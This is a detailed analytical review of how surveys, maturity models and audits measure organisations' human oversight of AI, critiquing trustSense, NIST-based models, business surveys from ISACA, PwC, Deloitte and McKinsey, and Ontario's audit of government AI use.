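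The 23 per cent said yes to an item about controlling autonomous systems, which is different from what the confidence question asked. On a second human oversight item, 37 per cent of organisations reported having mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions. This item is much closer to the wording of the confidence question. Using it reduces the gap to 21 points and moves human oversight from first place to joint sixth. Some organisations can also reasonably leave the item on autonomous systems blank. By their own description, only 37 per cent used AI agents and 32 per cent used machine learning, and a firm that uses AI only to draft its newsletters may have nothing autonomous to control.

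Other guardrails are just as sensitive to the choice of item:

| Guardrail | Highly confident | Practice the company chose | Gap | Another practice under the same guardrail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 58% | Measures for autonomous systems, 23% | 35 | A way for people to intervene, 37% | 21 |
| Contestability | 57% | Recourse for people harmed, 30% | 27 | A formal process to challenge decisions, 36% | 21 |
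| Transparency | 54% | Telling stakeholders about AI use, 41% | 13 | Public reporting of limitations, 25% | 29 |

The company's choice matches the confidence question better for transparency, while the alternative matches it better for the other two areas. Still, anyone who used the right-hand column would conclude that Australian organisations overestimated themselves most on transparency.

Some organisations are overconfident whichever practice their confidence is compared with. If 58 per cent are highly confident and 37 per cent have a way for people to intervene, at least 21 per cent must be highly confident without one. The share could be much higher, because some of the 37 per cent may not be highly confident. In the "Emerging" band, 40 per cent were highly confident and 17 per cent had a way for people to intervene.

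Some of these people may be right. A manager who reads every AI-written letter before it goes out may feel in control without thinking of this as a "mechanism". *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports on a monthly survey of small and medium businesses that the same company runs for the National AI Centre. About half of those using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers. Smaller organisations score lower on the index, so size can hardly explain why this figure is higher than 37 per cent. The difference is probably due to the survey's plainer wording and to checking an output being easier than building a way to override a system.

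Earlier editions reported larger gaps, but the fall since then does not show that organisations have become more realistic. In 2024, Fifth Quadrant found a gap of 49 points between average agreement with statements about the organisation's AI, such as that its leaders can be held accountable, and adoption of a selection of practices. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* cites a still earlier result, in which 82 per cent of businesses believed they practised responsible AI and fewer than 24 per cent had concrete measures. Agreeing with a flattering statement is easier than giving oneself 8 out of 10, so the change of question could account for much of the fall.

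Self-ratings may also depend on the setting. Survey respondents rated their capability to build a responsible AI system at 7.4 out of 10 on average. Users of the online tool, who answered a slightly different question about using AI responsibly, averaged 5.9. Perhaps people are more candid when the result is for their own use, or perhaps those who already have doubts are more likely to look for the tool.

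### One number for five dimensions

A score built from 45 practices can separate organisations that a count of five would group together. A single mistaken tick also matters less, since no practice is worth more than 3.3 points. Giving each dimension 20 points stops the longest list from dominating the total, but this weighting is a judgement about what matters, and it favours some organisations over others. An organisation with only the 24 practices for accountability, oversight, safety and resilience scores 40 and is "Developing", while one with only the other 21 scores 60 and is "Implementing".

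An organisation can also be rated "Leading" with none of the 13 accountability and oversight practices, because full marks in the other four dimensions give it a score of 80. It would explain its models well, test them and check them for bias, but it would have no one designated as responsible for them and no way for people to intervene. The cumulative levels of the software maturity model prevent strengths in some areas from offsetting a gap like this, and a minimum score in each dimension of the index would do the same.

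Such lopsided organisations may be rare. The "Leading" band averages 16 or 17 in every dimension and the "Emerging" band between 2 and 4, which suggests that the dimensions tend to rise together. This evidence is inconclusive, because a band's averages would look just as balanced if its organisations had different weaknesses. Some individual practices do lag behind the total score. For example, only half of the "Leading" organisations had checked a vendor's claims about the performance of AI models they bought.

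The index also records how many of ten riskier uses of AI, including recruitment, personalised pricing and AI agents, each organisation currently using AI has adopted. Average index scores rose from 34 in the group with the fewest such uses to 58 in the group with the most. Fifth Quadrant reads this as organisations matching their safeguards to their risks. The rise could partly reflect how people answer surveys, since respondents who tick many uses may also tick many practices. Even a score of 58 can leave serious gaps, as only 49 per cent of that group said that they tested their AI systems regularly and rigorously.

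## trustSense and NIST-based maturity models: rating teams and processes

Oversight depends on the people who do it as well as on formal mechanisms, but neither the Irish survey nor the Australian index rated those people. trustSense, an online tool from the Dutch company trustilio, is meant to rate them. Team members answer a questionnaire about how their team works, and the tool turns the answers into a maturity score and recommendations. The paper *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors all work for trustilio, presents the score as a measure of the maturity of human oversight.

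### Thirteen traits and one average

trustSense has four questionnaires. Three are for teams to rate themselves: technical teams that build AI systems, cybersecurity staff who defend them, and "domain users", such as clinicians or financial analysts, who act on the output. In the fourth, investigators describe a real or simulated attacker, and the tool classes the attacker's sophistication. The loan officers in the bank example would be domain users.

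The three team questionnaires cover thirteen traits:

- proactivity and threat awareness, resilience, problem-solving, and innovation and adaptability;
- responsibility and ethics, integrity, policy adherence, and privacy and compliance;
- collaboration and knowledge sharing, motivation and commitment, access to resources, and openness to interventions;
- technical proficiency, the only trait whose questions depend on the team's role. For loan officers, it would mean interpreting the model's outputs critically and recognising bias.

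Several of these traits resemble the Dagstuhl report's conditions for effective oversight, such as intentions that fit the role. But none of the thirteen descriptions mentions the authority to override or stop a system, which that report calls causal power. The similar-sounding trait "openness to interventions" means a willingness to accept outside feedback.

Kioskli and colleagues weighted all traits equally for transparency and to avoid subjective bias. As in the Australian index, high marks can offset a serious gap. If the loan officers gave themselves 5 for twelve traits and 1 for technical proficiency, they would average (12 × 5 + 1)/13 ≈ 4.7 out of 5, although by their own account they can't interpret the model's output.

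In teams of up to about eight, a manager gathers everyone's views, usually at a meeting, and submits one set of answers. An officer may hesitate to say in front of her manager that she has no time to read the files. In larger teams, each person answers through a shared anonymous link. The browser calculates their score and sends only that to the server, which adds it to a running total and discards the individual score. This protects people who admit to weaknesses, but it hides disagreement. Ten officers who each score 3.5 have the same average as five who score 5 and five who score 2, though in the second team an applicant's chances may depend on which officer handles the file.

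The advice for domain users depends on their score. Those with low scores should learn about the limits of AI and basic compliance, those in the middle should standardise their documentation and review outputs for bias, and those at the top should take part in governance and work across teams.

Scores can also change a risk assessment. Kioskli and colleagues describe AI-TAF, a risk framework by several of the same authors. An assessor lowers a system's risk by one level if the team responsible for it has at least medium maturity, and otherwise raises it by one level. A medium-risk system therefore becomes low-risk or high-risk depending on how its own team answered a questionnaire. Because the result depends so heavily on a self-assessment, it matters how well trustilio has tested the score.

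### How trustilio tested the tool

In workshops, practitioners from healthcare, media, shipping and cybersecurity reviewed the questions for clarity, relevance and completeness, and trustilio revised the wording, structure and scoring. The workshops give some assurance that the questions make sense to the people who will answer them, but can't show that people who answer favourably are good at oversight.

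The next test used scripts instead of real teams. The scripts simulated teams at different levels of experience, filled in the questionnaires automatically and recorded the resulting scores and advice. Low answers led to low scores and basic advice, while high answers led to high scores and advice about mentoring others. Ratings from the attacker questionnaire also rose with the inputs. The tool classed nine of the ten simulated attackers with very low inputs as "insufficient" and one as "basic", and it classed all ten with moderate inputs as "moderate".

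These results show that the software calculates scores correctly. The scripts that simulate experienced teams choose high answers, so their average scores are high. Scores would still rise with simulated experience if trustilio replaced every question with an unrelated one. Only a test on real teams could show whether high scorers catch more errors, or even whether experienced teams give higher answers.

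trustilio did try the tool at one mid-sized European healthcare provider that uses AI to help with diagnosis. The technical team averaged 3.9 out of 5, with lower marks for resilience and openness to interventions. The cybersecurity team averaged 3.5 and scored lower on motivation, which Kioskli and colleagues put down to fatigue from its workload. Managers responded with resilience workshops and mentoring between the teams. Three months later, the teams rated themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points higher on the traits that had been weak.

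The clinicians, who are best placed to notice a wrong diagnosis on the screen, did not take part. The gains are also hard to interpret. Staff who have just attended a resilience workshop have a reason to rate their own resilience higher, and traits chosen because they scored low tend to score somewhat higher the next time even without a workshop. The change is also small. In a team of ten, the average on a question rises by 0.3 if three people each move up one point. Kioskli and colleagues report no comparison group, and they don't explain how they obtained scores for separate traits when their published design sends the server one number per person.

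They acknowledge some of these problems, listing among the tool's limitations its reliance on self-reports, incomplete psychometric validation across sectors, and the short period over which they could link maturity to outcomes such as fewer incidents. They still call the tool "empirically validated", although so far mainly its arithmetic has been validated.

### A model scored by an evaluator

An organisation's processes leave more evidence than its team's character does. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity model in which an evaluator, from inside or outside the organisation, scores those processes and gives evidence for every score. The model's content comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US standards institute NIST published in 2023. NIST groups its recommendations under four headings: mapping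 risks, measuring them, managing them, and governing the whole effort.

The questionnaire turns these recommendations into 60 statements on nine topics. Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they leave out whatever does not yet apply to a system still in development. Four statements deal directly with human oversight. An organisation should:

- document the oversight processes the system needs;
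- document the system's limitations and the options for overseeing it, well enough to help people who make decisions with it;
- put oversight processes into practice;
- monitor appeals and overrides once the system is in use.

The evaluator rates each statement low, medium or high on three criteria. Coverage is how much of NIST's recommended activity the organisation carries out. Robustness is how well it does so, which depends on whether the work is regular, adaptable and covered by a company-wide policy, whether it has trained staff and enough resources, and whether senior management and the main business units are involved. Input diversity is how much the organisation draws on different people inside and outside it. Low, medium and high ratings are worth one, two and three points, and the total determines the score.

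| Total points | Score | Combinations of ratings that give it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 | 9 |
| 6–7 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose an evaluator scores the bank on the third oversight statement, which is about putting processes into practice (the ratings here are invented). The evaluator confirms from the log that officers review every refusal, but nobody checks approvals, so coverage is medium. The officers have training and a written procedure, but they complain of too little time and the bank has never revised the procedure, so robustness is also medium. The bank has consulted no applicants or consumer groups, so input diversity is low. These ratings total five points, which gives a score of 2.

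If the bank then consulted consumer groups and debt advisers thoroughly enough to earn a high rating for input diversity, its total would rise to seven and its score to 3, even if officers still caught only 25 of every 100 wrong refusals. If the officers instead doubled their catch rate just by reading more carefully, the score would stay at 2. Dotan and colleagues deliberately left results out, partly because concepts such as fairness depend heavily on context and they wanted organisations to decide how to measure them. They acknowledge that an organisation can therefore get a high maturity score and still do harm.

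Evidence can be a document, a description of its contents or the evaluator's experience of the company. Evaluators must also distinguish between finding no evidence of a practice and finding evidence that the organisation does not do it, because a score can depend on which documents they read. In their worked examples, Dotan and colleagues scored two companies on measuring risk, using one public document for each. OpenAI got 1 for a 1,200-word statement from April 2023, and Duolingo got 3 for an 18-page set of standards for its English test. The scores reflect only those documents, and either company may have done more than it published.

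Evaluators can average the scores under each NIST heading or for each area of responsibility, such as privacy or human oversight. Dotan and colleagues suggest that high scores for governing and low scores elsewhere may mean an organisation has policies that nobody carries out. An average for human oversight could hide the same problem if good documentation offset weak practice.

### Would two evaluators agree?

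Dotan and colleagues expect the guidelines to produce "vast variations in evaluator behaviors", at least for now, because people will differ over what counts as evidence and how much of it earns a high rating. In the bank example, a second evaluator could reasonably argue that the statement requires only an oversight process, which the bank has, and rate coverage as high. That change alone would raise the score from 2 to 3.

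They call this subjectivity "a feature, not a bug", since the aim is to give people a structured way to explain their judgements. This defence is fair when a team wants to find its own weak points, but much less convincing when a regulator or an investor wants to compare two banks rated by different evaluators.

The 2024 paper describes consultations and dry runs with start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics specialists, and plans for group trials in which evaluators' scores could be compared. In July 2024, IEEE-USA, the US organisation of the engineering association IEEE, published a 30-page version, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024).

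A Portuguese trial of another maturity model illustrates how far raters can differ. In *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Ferreira, Grilo and Maia (2025) asked 19 people at three companies and two research centres how far they agreed with 57 statements about their own organisation. At an IT company with 650 employees, the three participants were the chief technical officer, a team leader and a data analyst. One participant's answers put the company at the lowest of four levels in all 20 areas, and that person commented that the company was only taking its first steps in AI. Another agreed with most of the statements, which implied at least some awareness in most areas. The combined result matched neither view, putting the company at the lowest level in ten areas, the second-lowest in nine and the third in one.

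At a smaller company, which makes industrial automation systems, the four respondents broadly agreed, but the most senior was clearly more optimistic than the rest. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the pattern casts some doubt on surveys such as the Irish one, which relied on a single senior leader per organisation. Ferreira and colleagues followed the questionnaire with a group meeting at each organisation, where staff could discuss the results, an opportunity that an anonymous average does not provide.

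### When a higher level means less review

Even if raters agreed perfectly, a ladder would be useful only if higher rungs were better. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, give reasons to doubt this for human oversight. They interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defence, about how their organisations establish trust in generative AI when they build software. From the interviews they developed a "health check" with eight dimensions. One of them, human oversight posture, has five levels:

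1. None: people accept AI outputs without systematic review.
2. Reactive: people step in after someone has detected a problem.
3. Human-in-the-loop: people review outputs at set points before any action.
4. Human-on-the-loop: people monitor the system and intervene only exceptionally, depending on the risk of the action.
5. Strategic: people set the aims, limits and procedures for exceptions, and the AI works within them under limited supervision.

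Case-by-case review increases up to level 3 and then declines. An assessor who counted reviewed decisions might find hardly any at level 1 or level 5, even though a level 5 organisation, unlike a level 1 organisation, has thought hard about what its system is allowed to do.

Bosch and colleagues say that the levels are not stages of progression and that a higher level is not inherently better. They refuse to combine the eight dimensions into one score. Two of the researchers had earlier published a conventional five-level maturity model, but abandoned it after hearing how practitioners described their organisations. The upper levels are partly conjecture, extrapolated from where interviewees thought practice was heading, because level 3 was the norm, level 4 was rare and nobody reported working at level 5.

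A general AI maturity scale can also be mistaken for a measure of human oversight. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises one from Microsoft that runs from manual work to a completely automated system that continuously retrains its models. The scale grades how smoothly an organisation runs its machine learning. An organisation at the top may have excellent records and monitoring, but its rating does not show that people check more of what the system does.

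Reviewing fewer decisions can be better practice when attention is scarce and the organisation knows where errors are likely. The bank's two officers spend just under ten minutes on each of 2,000 refusals and catch 25 of the 100 errors. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors are among the 400 refusals closest to the model's threshold. If the officers reviewed only those 400 files, they would have 48 minutes for each. If they caught half of those 60 errors, they would find 30, five more than before, in the same working hours. However, the other 1,600 applicants would lose their individual review, and the bank would need to check a random sample of their files to make sure that errors had not become more common among them.

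One interviewee, who develops crew-planning software for airlines, found AI most valuable for recovering from disruptions, where the results of a decision appear within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where they take weeks. Bosch and colleagues conclude that measured outcomes are a poor basis for trust when failures are silent or slow to appear, or when a single failure would be catastrophic. That makes them poorly suited to lending, where borrowers take months to default and wrong refusals stay hidden. The bank therefore has more reason to keep reviewing individual cases than a firm that uses AI to sort its invoices.

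An engineer who worked on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at first, and their role reduced step by step as confidence in the system grew. He described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a controlled environment, the vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop, which worked.

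Bosch and colleagues derive what they call the alignment hypothesis from such cases. It holds that problems arise when an organisation gives AI more authority than its testing, data controls, technical containment and human oversight can support, and that safeguards beyond what the AI's authority requires create needless friction. A retail bank in the study required human review for every AI system, though its AI could only make suggestions, and the interviewee accepted the friction in return for lower risk.

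The hypothesis is plausible, but Bosch and colleagues have not tested it against incidents, and a test that compared only the level numbers could mislead. If an organisation's AI has authority at level 4 and its oversight is at level 3, the oversight seems too weak for the AI's authority. The organisation could raise its oversight to level 4 by replacing review before action with monitoring. Any gain in safety would depend on whether the monitors notice faults and can act in time, which the level number alone does not establish.

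### What validation would take

The first requirement is agreement between raters. Several evaluators would score the same organisations separately from the same evidence, and researchers would compare the results. Raw agreement can flatter a scale. In Dotan and colleagues' model, 22 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings give a score of 2 or 3. Two evaluators who chose every rating at random would therefore give the same score with a probability of

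(1² + 9² + 13² + 3² + 1²) / 27² = 261/729 ≈ 0.36,

and would be within one point of each other 82 per cent of the time. A report that evaluators "agreed to within one point in four cases out of five" would thus be no better than chance. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by luck.

Raters could agree on scores that measure something irrelevant, so the scores must also predict how many errors overseers catch. Researchers could score a group of loan teams, plant the same set of faulty files in each team's work and see whether teams with higher scores find more of them. Two teams, as in the healthcare pilot, are far too few. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.4 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study would need about 47 teams. If half the variation in scores came from disagreement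 between raters, the correlation would shrink to about 0.28 and the study would need about 96 teams.

Grading results separately from processes would at least show when the two diverge. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed such a model for outside assessors, who interview everyone from leaders to end users and examine data, code and documents. The assessors then give each aspect of a system separate grades for process and outcome, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The researchers tried the model on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The firm had already retired its tool and the agency was still testing its own, so neither trial could cover oversight in daily use.

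Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes. They think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations use the assessment and act on its recommendations while others carry on as before. Kioskli and colleagues propose something similar for trustSense, in which sites would adopt the tool at different times and researchers would compare its scores with incident logs. Incident counts could make better oversight look worse, because a team that starts to look properly will probably report more incidents at first. Planted errors avoid that problem, since the researchers know how many there are to find.

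## Business surveys by ISACA, PwC, Deloitte and McKinsey in 2026

Many of the figures on AI oversight come from business surveys, including four from 2026. ISACA (2026), the international association of IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) presents research by CIO.com, a publication for technology executives, and PwC UK. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations.

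Across the surveys, the share of organisations with good results ranges from 7 per cent to a little over a third. Much of that spread is probably because the surveys covered different things.

| Survey | Who answered | About what | What counted as strong or "mature" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | 3,400+ professionals in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology | How people oversee AI actions | No maturity level; the strictest answer was that people approve most actions beforehand | 36% |
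| PwC | IT leaders and other decision-makers, number not given | Human oversight of AI-supported decisions | Oversight "consistently embedded" across the organisation | 7% |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives at organisations that use AI daily | Governance of autonomous agents | A "mature model", not defined | 21% |
| McKinsey | People with responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment | Responsible AI, in five dimensions | Level 3 or higher of four levels | About a third in governance; mean score 2.3 |

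### How ISACA's respondents described oversight

ISACA asked how people oversee AI, which is easier to answer than whether an organisation is mature. In its global results, 36 per cent of respondents said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26 per cent said that humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11 per cent said that humans step in only when alerted to a possible problem. Twenty per cent did not know, and ISACA does not account for the remaining 7 per cent.

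At least 73 per cent of respondents described some form of human oversight, so the figures don't show that much AI activity appears to happen "without human oversight", as the association concluded. The share looks small only if oversight means approval beforehand, which would exclude all human-on-the-loop oversight. The 36 per cent is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure what proportion of AI actions anyone approves.

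The answers add up to less than 100 per cent, which suggests that each person could choose only one. Many organisations do several of these things at once. A bank might require an officer's approval for every loan refusal but let a chatbot answer questions about opening hours unless an alarm goes off. Its auditor would have to decide which practice to report. The term "AI-generated action" is also vague. Respondents most often named productivity and written content as their uses of AI, at 62 per cent each. A clerk who reads a chatbot's draft before sending it has arguably approved an AI action, but an auditor may not see it that way.

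The professionals in ISACA's poll were even less certain how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six per cent did not know, while 32 per cent thought it would take no more than an hour and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. About four in five of those who gave a time (32 out of 39) therefore chose an hour or less, so the poll is poor evidence that organisations are slow to stop their AI systems.

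In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 per cent of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that only 12 per cent said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. That leaves up to 49 per cent whose organisation had no documented process or did not test it regularly. By comparison, 68 per cent said their organisation had a comprehensive or limited AI policy. Of all the questions in the four surveys, the one about testing comes closest to measuring whether oversight operates in practice, because a regular test is an event that somebody can remember and date.

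ISACA also published separate results for Europe, based on 681 respondents who answered between 6 and 22 February. Of these, 40 per cent reported approval beforehand, 26 per cent reported review afterwards and 59 per cent did not know how fast they could halt a system. The differences from the global results are small, but ISACA's European announcement (2026) says the findings on oversight offer "some reassurance", whereas the global announcement calls human oversight "limited". The European announcement also infers that most organisations could leave a faulty system running for over half an hour, because only 21 per cent of respondents said they could stop one sooner, but this counts respondents who did not know as unable to stop a system in that time.

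### PwC's gaps and the choice of threshold

In PwC's survey, 93 per cent of decision-makers called AI oversight important or critical, but only 7 per cent had embedded it consistently across the organisation. 92 per cent of IT leaders had "high levels of confidence" in their ability to override AI outputs, but only 23 per cent were "completely confident" that their workforce understood AI's limitations.

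The second contrast compares a broad category with what sounds like the top answer on a scale, which can make a large difference. In ISACA's European results, 42 per cent of respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, but only 11 per cent were completely confident. The same people answered the same question, so the 31-point difference comes from the stricter threshold alone. If PwC's 92 per cent shrank in the same proportion, about 24 per cent would be completely confident of overriding AI outputs, and the 69-point gap would almost vanish. This is only an illustration, because the proportion may well be different for PwC's respondents. PwC could settle the matter by publishing both answers at the same threshold.

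PwC reasonably argues that being able to intervene is different from recognising when to do so, much as the Dagstuhl group separated causal power from epistemic access. Overriding a single output can also be as easy as deleting a chatbot's draft. So IT leaders can be right to feel confident about overrides even if most of ISACA's respondents don't know how long it would take to halt a whole system.

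The word "embedded" also sets a high standard. *UK tech leaders back AI, but skills & governance lag* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wavestone surveyed 200 senior IT leaders at large UK organisations, and 78 per cent cited human oversight as one of the building blocks they had introduced. Both results could be accurate if most organisations oversee some of their AI systems and very few oversee all of them consistently. PwC's own figures for "embedded" also differ. In a survey of 310 US business leaders, PwC (2025) placed 33 per cent of organisations at an "embedded" stage of responsible AI, a broader subject on which an organisation can score well without consistent human oversight.

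Answers about accountability also depend on how the question is worded. PwC found that in 63 per cent of organisations the technology function was accountable for AI-supported decisions. ISACA asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, and only 31 per cent of respondents named a chief information, technology or information security officer. Another 28 per cent named the board or executives. An IT department may well be accountable for a system's daily operation while the board is ultimately responsible for serious harm or errors.

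### Why PwC's 7 per cent does not confirm the Irish figure

PwC's 7 per cent is close to the 6.8 per cent of Irish organisations with mature oversight, but the two figures measure different things. PwC's figure concerns how consistently an organisation applies oversight, while the Irish figure is based on how many of five mechanisms an organisation reported.

The two groups of 7 per cent might have no kind of organisation in common. A company that has a person review the output of every AI system in every department, and does nothing else, could reasonably say that oversight is consistently embedded, yet it would be minimal under the Irish count. A company that tests, monitors, documents and reviews one system in its finance department, and ignores its other systems, would be mature under the Irish count but could not honestly claim consistency.

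Each figure also depends on the threshold chosen. If the Irish researchers had required two mechanisms instead of four, their result would have been 47 per cent. PwC's figure would presumably rise too if it included organisations that apply oversight in most areas, though PwC does not give that share. With so many surveys and possible thresholds, two surveys were likely to produce similar figures eventually.

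### "Mature" in Deloitte's and McKinsey's surveys

Deloitte reports that 21 per cent of companies have "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents", which are AI systems that take actions such as making purchases or changing other software. The report prints the questions behind its charts, but for this figure it gives neither the question nor a definition of "mature". The 21 per cent could therefore include both companies with a two-page policy and companies that monitor their agents in real time.

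Deloitte concludes that agents are spreading faster than the guardrails. It bases this on a comparison of present governance with future use, setting the 21 per cent of companies with mature governance against the 74 per cent that expect to use agents at least moderately within two years. Only 23 per cent used agents at least moderately at the time of the survey. Deloitte does not publish the overlap between this group and the companies with mature governance, so anywhere from none to nearly all of the companies using agents at that level could have had mature governance. Deloitte's worry about the future may still be justified, but the fieldwork took place in August and September 2025, so it cannot show how well companies govern the agents they have adopted since.

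McKinsey rated respondents' maturity itself, by assessing their answers against its own model, which covers strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on agents. It does not publish the scoring rule with the results. The mean score rose from 2.0 in the previous edition to 2.3, and McKinsey treats this as an improvement.

A rise of that size in samples of several hundred is unlikely to be due to chance, but changes in the survey could account for some of it. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports the previous edition, which had more than 750 respondents and used a model with four dimensions. The new dimension, controls on agents, is among the weakest, so adding it probably lowered the average. A change in the mix of countries could have raised it. In the previous edition the United States averaged 2.4 and India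 2.5, well above the overall mean, so a sample with more organisations from those countries would score higher even if no organisation had improved.

McKinsey's most useful result for oversight may be that organisations scored higher when someone was clearly responsible for responsible AI. Those that had assigned this responsibility, particularly to a dedicated AI governance role or an internal audit or ethics team, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. Some of this gap may be circular, because having an owner could itself raise the governance score. But if the five dimensions count equally, explaining the whole 0.8 gap this way would require a governance score 4 points higher, which is more than the distance from the first level to the fourth.

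Spending is a more plausible alternative explanation, because organisations that invest at least $25 million in responsible AI also score higher and can afford specialist staff. Where an organisation has an AI governance lead, that person is also an obvious choice to answer the survey, and would then be rating their own work.

### Respondents, recruitment and sponsors

In ISACA's poll, 20 per cent of respondents did not know how people oversee AI in their organisation, whereas only 4 per cent of the Irish leaders were unsure which mechanisms they had. ISACA's respondents are unlikely to know less, since auditors and security staff work more closely with the controls than most chief executives do. Senior leaders are probably more willing to give an answer, or ISACA's poll made it easier to admit not knowing. When a survey has no "don't know" option, respondents who don't know have to guess.

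A respondent's job can also affect their answer. An IT leader who says that nobody can override the company's AI is admitting a failure of their own department. Auditors may be quicker to notice missing controls because finding them is their job.

None of these organisations explains how it found its respondents. ISACA probably invited many of its more than 195,000 members, and if so, those interested in AI were more likely to reply. The 38 per cent "of organizations" that ISACA says have a comprehensive AI policy is a percentage of respondents, several of whom may work for the same employer. Deloitte's number of respondents in each country is always a multiple of five, from 5 in Oman to 1,200 in the United States, which suggests that it filled a quota for each country. US respondents make up 37 per cent of the sample, and Deloitte mentions no weighting.

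The size of these samples does little to reduce bias from self-selection. If ISACA had drawn 3,400 professionals at random, the margin of error on its 36 per cent would be about 1.6 percentage points. But a volunteer sample is not drawn from a complete list of people, and statistical corrections then depend on strong assumptions about who takes part, as the US government research office OPRE (2024) explains. The American Association for Public Opinion Research considers a margin of error for an opt-in sample misleading, as quoted by the pollster Gary Langer (2026). ISACA's *The AI Reality* (2024) gave a margin of 2 points. ISACA's 2026 announcements omit the margin, which is an improvement, but the global ones also omit the fieldwork dates.

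AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) asks researchers to publish the exact wording of their questions, the method of recruitment, the dates, the number of respondents and any weighting. Deloitte comes closest to meeting this standard, giving dates, eligibility rules, country totals and the wording of many questions. McKinsey gives dates and an approximate number of organisations. PwC's article gives neither dates nor the number of respondents. None of the four publishes a full questionnaire.

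All four organisations can also gain from a finding that oversight falls short. ISACA's global announcement promotes its courses and three new credentials in AI audit, security and risk. In a video PwC made with CIO.com, *Drive successful AI through good governance, oversight and accountability*, two PwC executives present governance as a competitive advantage and describe their work for clients. Deloitte and McKinsey advise companies on AI as well.

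Companies that sell AI software have the opposite interest. SAP Engagement Cloud surveyed more than 750 IT decision-makers at UK enterprises, and 79 per cent said that AI assistants had raised productivity without reducing human control (Salivio, 2026, *UK firms embed AI in workflows but keep human control*). That statement combines two claims, so respondents who agreed with only one had no good way to answer. A sponsor can get a convenient result without falsifying anything, by choosing the question, the threshold and the wording of the headline.

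### What the surveys support together

Despite these faults, the results are fairly consistent. Roughly three-quarters of respondents say their organisation has some human oversight, as in the ISACA and Wavestone surveys. The share falls to between 7 per cent and about a third when surveyors ask about consistent, tested or mature practice. Some fall is expected, since oversight that covers every system cannot be more common than oversight that covers at least one. But the drop is large, even though respondents have some reason to flatter their own organisations. Partial oversight, which covers some systems or exists as an untested procedure, is therefore probably usual among the fairly large, AI-using organisations that dominate these surveys, although the surveys cannot establish the exact share.

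ISACA's finding about halting systems is also hard to dismiss, because if the poll attracted professionals with an unusual interest in AI, their colleagues probably know even less about how to stop a system. An organisation can manage without its auditor knowing how if an on-call engineer does, but ISACA did not ask whether anyone else knew.

None of the surveys reported how many AI errors people had caught. About 8 per cent of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported AI incidents, but an organisation can report only the incidents it has noticed. Better questions would cover events that leave a record, such as when the organisation last practised shutting down an AI system and how many minutes it took. Respondents would have to look up the answer or admit they had none, and an outsider could check it against the log.

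## The Ontario Auditor General's audit of government AI use

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is a performance audit, an independent examination of whether an organisation's arrangements exist and work. The Canadian province had an AI strategy, a directive on responsible use, a training course and a committee to review AI projects. But the auditors found that 94 per cent of government staff's use of generative AI was on unapproved websites, and that 3 per cent of staff had completed the course.

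Companies also have audits, but the results usually go to managers and the board. Companies seldom publish them, though exceptions include some outside reviews of AI developers. An auditor general reports to the legislature, so anyone can read what the auditors asked, what they found and how the government replied.

### Criteria and evidence

The auditors examined the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which leads on AI for the Ontario Public Service. They assessed whether the ministry had effective processes to develop an AI strategy and govern AI use, to choose and introduce secure tools, and to identify the staff and skills it needed.

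They broke these questions down into nine criteria describing what they would expect to find in a well-run organisation. Under one criterion, they expected a governance structure that monitors compliance with the government's AI rules and corrects breaches. Under others, they expected targets for AI adoption and relevant training in safe use. The ministry's senior managers accepted the criteria as suitable. None of the nine covered how well people check what AI systems produce.

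The audit ran from January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, including members of the committee that reviews AI projects, and read policies, cybersecurity assessments, procurement files and usage statistics. They also checked whether a selection of AI projects from five financial years complied with the directive, but did not publish how many they checked or how many complied.

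### Approved and unapproved websites

Microsoft Defender, a security tool, records which AI websites government staff open and gives each site a security score from 0 to 10. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 of the 55,000 staff opened about 400 such sites. The auditors classed 244 of the sites, about 60 per cent, as unsafe or unsecured because they scored 5 or less. The ministry was sometimes slow to block a site even after a public warning. For example, when the federal and British Columbia governments blocked one AI website in February 2025, Ontario warned its staff that month but did not block the site until March.

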